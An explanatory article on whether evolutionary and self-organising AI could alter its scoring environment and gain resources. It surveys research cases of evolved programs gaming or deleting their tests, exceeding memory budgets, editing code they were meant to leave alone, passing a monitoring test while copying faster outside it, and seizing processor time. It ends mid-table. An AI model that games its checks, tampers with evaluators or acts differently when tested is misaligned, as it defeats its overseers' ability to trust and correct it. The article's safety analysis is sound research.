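# Could an evolutionary or self-organising AI reshape its environment and acquire resources?

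## What evolutionary and self-organising AI is, and the argument that it could seek resources

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on biological evolution. It makes many variants of a design or computer program, scores each one, discards the low scorers and builds the next round from the high scorers. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good solution but do not know how to specify one. Self-organising systems are loosely related. Their order arises from local interactions among their parts, without a central plan and often without a set score. Both can produce behaviour that nobody explicitly programmed, which leads to one worry in AI safety. If a program could score higher by altering its surroundings or gaining more computing power, money or access, a process that keeps high scorers might keep programs that do so, even though nobody asked for it.

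### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, which may be random or poor. Variation produces new candidates by mutation (a small change to one parent) or crossover (joining parts of two parents). The algorithm runs or inspects every candidate and gives it a numerical score. Selection keeps the candidates with good scores as parents and discards the others. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the algorithm reaches its computing limit.

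An evolutionary algorithm could, for example, plan the route of a delivery van that leaves a depot, visits four customers and drives back. The streets form a grid, and the customers' positions, in blocks east and north of the depot, are A (0, 2), B (2, 4), C (4, 2) and D (3, 0). Each variant is an order of visits, and its score is the number of blocks driven, so lower is better. The route BACD is 20 blocks long: 6 to B, 4 to A, 4 to C, 3 to D and 3 back to the depot. The algorithm begins with four random routes. In each round it keeps the two shortest and makes one new route from each by swapping two customers.

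| Round | Population, with blocks driven | Routes kept | New routes, one swap each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BDAC 26, BADC 24, ADBC 22, BACD 20 | BACD, ADBC | DACB 22, ACBD 18 |
| 2 | BACD 20, ADBC 22, DACB 22, ACBD 18 | ACBD, BACD | ABCD 16, CABD 22 |

After two rounds the population contains ABCD, which is 16 blocks long, and no route through this town is shorter. The algorithm made each swap without checking whether it would help, and two of the four made the route longer. ABCD descends from ADBC, the weaker of the two routes that survived round 1. These algorithms keep a population partly because keeping only the current best would discard routes like ADBC.

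### AlphaEvolve

The best-known current system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent in which large language models, systems trained on text that can also write software, directly edit an algorithm to improve it. The language model replaces the blind swap. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the model receives some of the better-scoring programs from the population, along with any advice from the user, and writes modified versions. An evaluator, which the user typically supplies, then runs each new program and returns a numerical score.

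*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same loop from the operator's side. A programmer writes the task instructions, some initial code and the evaluator. The system compiles and scores the programs that the language models produce, and adds only correct, high-ranking ones to the database from which it picks later parents. The ranking also depends on features such as a program's length and complexity, to keep the population from becoming near-copies of one program.

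In most of the mathematical work by Georgiev and colleagues, each evolving program searched for the best mathematical object it could find in a fixed time, say 100 seconds, rather than building one directly. The program was scored on the object it found. Across 67 problems, the system matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. On one fairly simple problem, many runs with a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars' worth of model calls.

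Google has also used the method to evolve a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. The rule aims to recover what VentureBeat's trade-press report *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls stranded resources, such as processors left idle because their machine has run out of memory. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

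That is a great deal of computing for a company of Google's size, and the rule that saves it came from a process that keeps whatever scores well. But Google's staff decided to put the rule into production, and the freed capacity lets the company run more tasks on the same machines. The rule is a short piece of readable code that has no control over the capacity it frees. AlphaEvolve also made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which Google DeepMind reports cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is closer to a loop, because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini language models, but engineers still chose to install the evolved program.

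AlphaEvolve has since been used for more tasks, but that arrangement has not changed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in the design of the company's next AI chips. It also credits AlphaEvolve with a 20% cut in the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and with finding better rules for managing cached data in two days, where earlier work had taken months. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for outside companies, and general release followed. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%, on a problem similar to the van problem but much larger. Customers write the starting program and the evaluator, and they deploy the result. A director at the software firm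 JetBrains told them that "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

### What the designers want, what the score measures, what a variant aims at

The fitness function is the rule that gives each variant a score, which determines how far the algorithm keeps and copies that variant. Calling this function the system's goal, as people often do, conflates three things that can differ.

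The designers have a goal, which in the van example might be to get the driver home by five. The score measures something else, the number of blocks, and doesn't account for traffic or for a customer who is only in after lunch. The variant, ABCD, is a list of four letters and has no goal.

A gap between what designers want and what they score is a practical problem well before it is a safety problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer the search to valid solutions. Designers sometimes create the gap on purpose. For a puzzle about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues cared about the number of touching cylinders but scored the distances between cylinders, because that score rewards a near miss over a wide one. The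 search went faster and did better as a result. In other cases the gap was unwanted. Where a solution had to be positive everywhere, an evaluator that checked only a finite set of points could miss failures between them, and the search found such loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon", though it requires no intention to cheat, since the algorithm was only keeping candidates that passed its test.

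It is harder to say what a variant aims at when variants are programs. An evolved search procedure compares candidate objects and keeps the better ones, so in a thin sense it pursues a good object. It does not pursue its own survival in the population, and it need not represent that a population exists. A more elaborate variant might be a planner, a system that represents outcomes and chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about the outcomes it favours. Selection distinguishes these variants only by what they do under test, so the algorithm treats a simple trick and a far-sighted plan alike if they earn the same score.

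Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training a system on a score, also strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the designers intended it. It adjusts one system, whereas an evolutionary algorithm breeds many. The system acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure changes its internal settings to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning can also use rewards for single steps within a task, while an evolutionary algorithm can work with one score for the whole performance. Reinforcement learning has contributed far more than evolutionary search to today's most capable AI agents, so their behaviour is evidence about evolved systems mainly because both methods strengthen whatever raises the score.

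### Selection without a set score

Self-organisation by itself involves no selection. Wind and sand form regular dunes, and starlings form a flock by each reacting to its neighbours. But a dune does not leave copies that inherit its shape. Selection begins when the parts of such a system are replicators, meaning things that get copied and whose features affect how often they are copied.

Suppose a computer's memory holds many small programs that copy themselves into free space, sometimes with errors. If an error produces a program that copies itself in half the time, that program will leave more descendants than its neighbours, and its kind will soon fill most of the memory. Once the memory is full, a program that can overwrite others, or protect itself from being overwritten, also leaves more descendants. As in the van example, there is a population, variation, unequal survival and repetition,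 but here nobody has written a rule for scoring the programs.

Biologists define "fitness" as the number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves, which fits this case better than the engineers' meaning. In AlphaEvolve, a variant's score from a person's evaluator determines that number. Among the self-copying programs, it depends on whatever helps a program persist and spread in that memory, and an observer can only measure it afterwards. No designer gave these programs a purpose, and they have no score that anyone could correct, though whoever runs the machine can still change its rules or switch it off.

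### The argument in five premises

The worry that an AI could seek resources combines several claims that are easier to test separately. The wording below is a reconstruction and does not come from any single author. "Resources" means anything that helps a system reach a score or goal, such as computing power, memory, energy, money, data, and access to accounts or machines.

1. Score: a variant can raise its score by changing its surroundings or by gaining resources.
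2. Discovery: the search finds variants that do so.
3. Spread: selection favours these variants despite human checks, so that they multiply and come into use.
4. Carry-over: the behaviour extends beyond the setting that selected it.
5. Power: the resources gained suffice to obtain technologies able to reshape the world on a large scale.

If all five hold, a search that people set up for an ordinary purpose could produce a system with great power over its surroundings, even though no one intended it.

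The premise about score concerns the scoring environment, which is everything that can affect a variant's score: the task, the test code, the hardware, other programs and people. A van route cannot change any of these. But if the variants are programs that compute routes and have permission to edit the map file, one that places every customer next door to the depot will easily beat ABCD. More hardware can also help. A search procedure with 100 seconds to run could examine more candidates on ten times as many processors, and its score would often rise.

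The search may not find such a variant, even if it would score well. Randomly swapping letters never produces a command to edit a file, but a language model trained on a lot of software might write one on the first day. The search can reach still more variants when it can change the agent's own code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites itself. The argument also assumes that the variant would spread. Its higher score favours this, but the people who read the code, repair the evaluator and decide what to release could stop it.

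The carry-over premise extends the argument beyond the laboratory. A program that edits one particular map file has a trick that works in one place, but the argument requires a general disposition to acquire whatever is useful in any environment. Selection could produce this disposition by producing planners. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, planners with very different final goals would share instrumental goals such as gaining resources. The premises about score, discovery and spread do not depend on that thesis, since a variant can gather resources without planning. The last premise depends on what a system can do with resources and how quickly, including whether computing power can substitute for laboratories, factories and people's cooperation.

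Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. For illustration, if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given those before it, the full conclusion would have about a 17% chance. The premises about score, discovery and spread would be enough to support a milder conclusion, that a company could end up using programs that take more than their share of its machines.

The argument is different for self-copying programs. Their "score" is the number of copies they leave, and copies take up memory and use processor time, so gaining resources is very close to succeeding. To spread, a program no longer has to get past an evaluator, only past whoever controls the machine. The carry-over and power conditions are as hard to meet as before, because a program that has taken over one computer's memory still has to get out of that computer.

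## How evolved programs exploit and change the environment that scores them

The premises about score and discovery are the easiest of the five to test, because researchers have run evolutionary searches for decades and have often examined the results closely.

A variant's score results from a chain of physical events. A processor runs the variant, the variant reads and writes files or drives a motor, and another program records the result. A variant can change its score by affecting any of these events. Editing the map file, as in the van example, is one way to do so.

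Selection can build on such a channel only if some variant affects it, even by accident. The effect on the score must also stand out from measurement noise, and the variant's copies must inherit whatever caused it. None of this requires the program to represent the channel or the engineers to know that it exists. Foresight would help in one respect, because a planner could take several useless steps to reach a useful one, whereas blind variation mostly depends on steps that raise the score or at least lower it only slightly.

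AI safety researchers call it specification gaming when a variant earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Papers on evolutionary search often call this "reward hacking". A variant can also use an unexpected channel to do what its designers wanted, which is not gaming.

### Circuits that used their laboratory

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved circuits on a real chip instead of in a simulation. He used a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can reset. Each variant was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components such as capacitors,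 but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones take up to a millisecond to repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. If i is the total for one burst, the fitness function was:

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the 10 kHz bursts) |

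A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed between the tones. The small difference between the constants k₁ and k₂ closed a loophole. With both set to 1, a useless circuit that connected its input straight to its output earned some credit, because the measurement itself varied slightly with the tone, and the search got stuck on such circuits. An earlier scoring method had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so it gave no credit for the small improvements that blind search needs.

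The population of 50 evolved for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between 5 and 0 volts. Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 did, including some with no wired path to the output. Freezing one of these severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

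The circuit did its job, so this was not specification gaming. But selection had used a physical effect outside the chip's intended logic, as the discovery premise requires. The result also bears on carry-over, because the particular solution was local but the population could quickly find a new one. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

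*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a later experiment in which the scoring itself went wrong. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, and set a target of 25,000 times a second. He allowed ten transistors and no capacitors. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so he rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, and added a reward for a steady frequency close to the target. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

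Some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement for the circuits to score well. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. In earlier experiments, circuits had sent current to ground through the oscilloscope that measured them, and they failed if someone unplugged it. Some working oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

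Bird and Layzell conclude that evolution on unconstrained hardware could exploit any physical characteristic that influences a circuit. They argue that a simulation is far more restrictive because it contains only the interactions its programmer put in. But programmers also introduce mistakes, which evolution can exploit.

### Using flaws, altering the test and taking resources

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered first-hand accounts of such surprises from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as "greatest hits", so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. In most cases of gaming, the variant used a flaw already present in its surroundings. The table gives six examples.

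| Task | What earned the high score | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty sorting program | Returning an empty list | The tests counted an empty list as sorted |
| Repair a program without using too much processor time | Sleeping forever | A sleeping program uses no processor time |
| Learn which objects are poisonous | Eating every other object | Food and poison always alternated |
| Brake an aircraft landing on a ship | Applying an enormous force | The number overflowed, and the simulator recorded zero force |
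| Move a soft robot across the ground | Shrinking to a few cells | Small bodies got coarser physics, which let them sink into the ground and bounce out |
| Play the video game Q\*bert | A particular sequence of moves on the first level | The game kept adding points and never moved on to the next level |

An evolved program can go further and alter the test that scores it. In one set of experiments, GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software, scored candidate programs by comparing their output with target answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all the other candidates.

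The deletion also raised rival programs' scores to the maximum, so it gave the program responsible no advantage over them. A variant that improves conditions for everyone may change its environment dramatically, but selection will favour it only if it gains more than its competitors.

Another program won by exhausting its opponents' memory. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. When one entry, an evolved neural network, named an extremely distant square, its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network sabotaged its opponents but acquired no memory for itself.

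Some evolved programs have come closer to acquiring resources. In early experiments on breeding computer programs, the programs grew longer over the generations and filled up with code that did nothing, until the runs became very slow. The extra code protected offspring, because a random change was then more likely to hit code that did nothing than code that mattered. Selection had therefore favoured programs that used more memory and processor time, although nobody wanted this and it did not improve their scores. In Tierra, a world of self-copying programs without a set score, some programs went further and took over their neighbours' processors.

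### Selection for changing future inputs

All these exploits improved a program's score in the test where it used them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether selection can favour a program that accepts a worse result now to make its later tests easier. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change that a system's behaviour causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

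A program has an incentive to change the environment that scores it whenever doing so would raise its score. Many learning methods never lead it to act on that incentive, because they correct only its current error. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They suspected that adding an evolutionary process on top of the learning method would reveal it.

They tested population-based training, in which several learners train side by side, each in the ordinary way. After a set number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop ranks the learners and overwrites the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. It normally also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. This is an evolutionary algorithm whose variants also learn during their lifetimes.

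The researchers first built two tiny problems in which they could be confident of detecting the effect. In one, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both numbers average zero, so the right prediction is always zero for both. But if the program's prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step, but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next.

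The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the agents to learn from the current reward only, so they wanted to see defection. Cooperation meant that an agent was giving up reward now and improving its own future conditions.

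Learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either problem without the outer loop, but they often did with population-based training and a large population. Larger populations made this more common because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well over time. Shorter intervals also made it more common by giving the outer loop more chances to copy such a learner.

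One cause is that the outer loop scores learners over a longer period than their own learning rule does. This can't be the only cause, because the effect also appeared when the outer loop copied learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation also contributed. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. When they tested this using Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, with no outer loop, the agent ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Evolutionary selection therefore brought out the behaviour reliably but wasn't required for it.

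Their third environment was a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the article type for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Showing a type of article always increases that user type's interest in it. Users who like what they see become more likely to return, and the others become less likely to. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each and scored the learners on the accuracy of their predictions. They compared results from the same starting conditions with and without the outer loop. Here the outer loop only replaced low scorers with copies of high scorers, without randomly changing the learners' settings.

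Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and changed their interests more overall. Compared with ordinary learners of the same accuracy, learners trained this way caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. A recommender apparently has to be fairly good at its task before selection can favour it for changing its audience.

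The researchers call this model extremely crude, and they built the drift in users' interests into it, so we can't tell from the results how far a real news service would change its readers. They did find that, with the same learners and scoring rule, adding selection across a population increased the learners' effect on their own future inputs. No learner needed a plan, because the outer loop copied whichever ones had made their conditions easier.

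Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner improves its surroundings, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, a competitor, as with GenProg's deleted files, so selection no longer rewards the improvement. In the two small problems, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news service, it did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think the method suits that environment badly because the copies become different over time, and the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

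### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In these experiments, people had decided in advance most of what a variant could change about itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent edit all of its own code. The agent is a language model plus the software around it, which supplies tools and a way of working. Only the software evolves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead of requiring a proof.

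A run begins with one simple agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its performance logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to make a new agent. The system scores this agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive because they may lead to strong ones, as the route ADBC did in the van example.

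After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of these gains were general rather than specific to one test. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although it had never been evolved on Polyglot. It also kept its advantage when the researchers swapped in a different language model. Its improved working methods transferred much better than the physical trick in Thompson's circuit.

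Some of the evolved behaviours use more computing, such as making several attempts at a problem and calling a language model again to choose the best one. This is a legitimate way to program better and also an ordinary instance of the score premise. The researchers capped computing use by limiting the time for each execution. They also confined the agents to isolated software environments with limited network access, and the agents could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents.

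Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate run, the score was meant to reward agents that stopped inventing the results of tools they had not used, and one variant got a perfect score by satisfying the check without fixing the fault.

Later systems have extended the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents also let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This gives a search more ways to improve, but also more ways it could raise the score without improving the work.

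### Scoring exploits in 2026

Some changes that language models propose exploit the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of AlphaEvolve users, calls reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern" in that system. One evolved program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. A critique agent, built on the AlphaEvolve team's knowledge of common loopholes, reviewed each experiment before it began. It caught many of the usual problems, but new exploits were still common during the search.

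Evolved programs have exceeded their memory limits when the evaluator did not enforce them. As a language model works through a text, it stores intermediate results in a memory called the KV cache, and an eviction policy decides which entries to drop when space is short. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search for better policies, each of which had a fixed budget of entries to keep, but the evaluator did not check that policies stayed within it. In one batch, two of the four runs produced programs that omitted the step that cut the list to size, and these programs scored the same as a model with no compression. They did not take memory from other programs, but exceeding the budget improved their scores, and the search kept them.

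The researchers added the missing check and repaired both programs. In a later, larger run, a program scored higher because the language model had changed code that the search was supposed to leave alone. Markers in the file showed which part could evolve, but OpenEvolve, the software that ran the search, did not enforce them when the model submitted its changes as edits. The researchers rejected the winner and instead reported an earlier program that the search had discarded.

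Other teams have found different exploits. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better software to place around a programming agent. One variant got perfect marks for both function and security on the 30 tasks used in the search, compared with a combined score of 46.7 for the unevolved software, but the researchers found that the result was an artefact. When they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, it repeatedly produced agents fitted to the particular tasks in the search. They therefore judge security on tasks that the search does not use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an evolutionary search for weaknesses in one language model began exploiting the model that scored it, until the researchers changed the scoring method.

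*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a program whose exploit inflates its score can be chosen as a parent so often that its descendants fill the population and further search becomes pointless. In Vesper, the system the paper introduces, a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the test and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. The paper claims that no earlier framework could detect the problem. This check should stop many crude exploits, but the checking agent also becomes part of the scoring environment. A candidate that gets past it by being hard to read will leave descendants, even if nothing in the candidate represents the checker.

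### Whether these are only bugs

A sceptic can accept all these results and still think they lend little support to the larger worry. They come from small, closed tests with ordinary programming errors. Once people noticed the exploits and repaired the tests, the searches often produced what the researchers had wanted. Lehman and colleagues report that in the GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. The exploits were also useless outside the tests. No customer would install a sorting program that returns an empty list, so specification gaming usually wastes researchers' time rather than producing a program that spreads.

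This is a fair description of most of the known cases, but they are known only because someone noticed them, and many were noticed because their scores were too good to believe. The aircraft brake scored close to perfect almost at once, the GenProg candidates all got full marks together, and the cache policies matched a model with no compression. An exploit that improved a score by 3% would not raise the same suspicion. The recommender's exploit would be even harder to notice, because its predictions were accurate and its code had no errors.

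Attempts to fix an exploit can also fail. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study self-copying digital organisms without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly outside it.

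Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main environment. Copying rates kept rising, because some organisms, though they were short programs with no concept of a test, now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria's third design worked. It tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removed, as they arose, any organisms that would have copied faster than their ancestors.

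A system also has more channels to exploit in a more complex environment. An evolved circuit could use whatever was electrically active in its laboratory. A programming agent may have access to a file system, a network connection, passwords and other people's software, and language-model agents trained by other methods have already exploited some of these. Isolation and fixed budgets close many such channels, which is probably one reason so few evolved programs are known to have gained resources from outside their tests. But companies have to reopen some of those channels for agents to do useful work.

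## Programs that compete for resources without a set goal

Somebody wrote the scoring rule for most of the programs described so far. Self-copying programs have no such rule, so for them the discovery premise concerns whether programs that gain resources arise when success means only leaving copies.

Programs that copy themselves need memory and processor time, so they start competing for both once the memory is full. The ecologist Thomas Ray compared processor time to the sunlight that powers living things, and memory to the space they live in. He built a simulated world called Tierra to see what would evolve under these conditions.

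### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. He wrote an 80-instruction program, the ancestor, that could only copy itself, and placed one copy in the soup. Of the 80 instructions, 48 were blanks, which do nothing when they run. There were two kinds of blank, and patterns of four blanks labelled places in the code.

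To copy itself, the ancestor searched for the labels at its beginning and end and subtracted one address from the other to find its length. It requested a block of memory of that length from the operating system and called its copying routine, which copied the instructions one at a time. Then it issued a command to divide. The offspring received its own simulated processor, and both programs continued to copy themselves.

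Two parts of the operating system shared out the resources. The "slicer" gave each program a short turn of processor time in rotation. Ray could make all turns equal, which favoured short programs because they needed fewer turns to finish a copy, or make them proportional to program length, which favoured neither short nor long ones. Once the soup was about 80% full, the "reaper" began removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and programs moved up when they caused errors, so old and faulty ones were generally removed first.

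A program could write only to its own memory and to the block where it was building its offspring, but it could read and run any other program's code. Programs varied because the system introduced random errors, flipping about one bit for every 10,000 instructions it ran and doing so more often while programs were copying themselves.

The ancestor's descendants filled the soup after about 400,000 instructions had run. Shorter and faster programs then evolved. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. But much of the evolution Ray saw consisted of new ways for programs to exploit one another.

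One of these began with a single flipped bit, which turned the label on the copying routine into the label for the end of the program. A program with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that part, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls the missing routine, the system searches outward through memory for a matching label and may find one in a neighbour. The offspring then runs the neighbour's copying code and copies itself. Ray called such programs parasites. They used their own processor time and did not damage their hosts, but they competed with the hosts for space and copied faster because they were shorter. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

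When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed. The errors moved the parasites up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey. Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance. The 45-instruction parasite could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely, but it soon died out among these hosts. A 51-instruction parasite descended from it overcame the resistance, though 14 other parasites of the same length could not.

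Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites went further and captured processor time. A parasite can find and run a hyper-parasite's copying routine. When the routine finishes, it jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code instead of returning control to the parasite, as an ordinary routine would. That code loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. One program that did this differed from the ancestor by only 19 instructions.

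The hyper-parasites took processor time from other programs and left more copies as a result, which is what the discovery premise requires. They had no plan and no representation of processor time or of other programs. Ray's rules made this possible by letting programs run one another's code. If he had forbidden that, this strategy could not have evolved, though another might have.

### Niche construction

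The hyper-parasites also changed the conditions under which later programs evolved. Biologists call this niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings and so affect which of their descendants do well. A beaver's dam, for example, creates a pond, which favours beavers with traits that suit life in water.

In Tierra, the hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. A program with similar neighbours on both sides could depend on them. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only in groups, because each relied on the end of the program before it to pass control back to its own beginning. This let them use shorter labels, which made them 24% shorter than the ancestor. Later, programs of 27 instructions evolved that sat between two cooperating neighbours and captured control as it passed between them.

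Each hyper-parasite spread because of what it took from parasites. The population became more uniform as a by-product, which gave no hyper-parasite an advantage over the others. A population can therefore reshape its environment considerably even when selection does not favour the reshaping itself. Similarly, the deletion of the answer files in the GenProg experiments helped every candidate equally.

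### Avida

Like Tierra, the later system Avida starts with a self-copying program that a person wrote (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, *Computational Life*, 2024). But in Avida, the experimenter can influence evolution by giving programs extra processor time for performing certain computations. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, found that his programs evolved to pass his test and copy themselves quickly elsewhere.

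In Avida, a program that completes a rewarded task gets more processing time, so it can copy itself sooner than its neighbours. The experimenter does not rank the programs or choose which to copy. Avida therefore lies between an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and Tierra. People can use it to get useful work from self-copying programs, but, as in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, what they reward can differ from what they want.

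### Self-copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also did without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, which move two pointers, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and form loops. Most byte values do nothing.

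In each round, or epoch, the software joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one program for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. No program enters or leaves, so a program can spread only by overwriting others. The researchers write the simplest case like a chemical reaction, where S is a self-copying program and F is whatever program it meets, its "food":

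S + F → 2S

Such programs were difficult to spot directly, so the researchers looked for the moment when copies took over the soup. They used a measure called high-order entropy, which is the information per byte estimated from the frequencies of individual bytes, minus the compressed size per byte. It is close to zero for random data, which hardly compresses, and jumps when copies fill the soup, because copies compress very well.

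Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Takeovers happened about as often without random mutation, so the programs' changes to one another were enough to produce them. When the researchers stopped the runs after 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 had a takeover, which suggests that the random starting code rarely contained a successful self-copier. Even when they added a handwritten self-copier, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs, since other programs could destroy it before it spread.

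The population changed abruptly once self-copying programs became established. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first self-copying program appeared after about 2,350 epochs. It could not handle zeros in the soup, and after a period of "zero-poisoning", a different family of programs took over. On a two-dimensional grid, where programs could interact only with near neighbours, self-copiers spread in a wave and several versions competed for space.

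Whether self-copying programs arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a variant of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes. They built a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes, but no self-copier arose in either version, even after billions of executions. When they placed a handwritten one in the soup, its copies often took over, so selection would have favoured a self-copier if one had arisen.

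Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another. A follow-up by some of the same researchers qualifies this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs a program repeatedly beside random data and checks whether most of its bytes survive in its copies. The detector let them find the first self-copier even if it died out before taking over, and compare interaction and random generation as sources of self-copiers.

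| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
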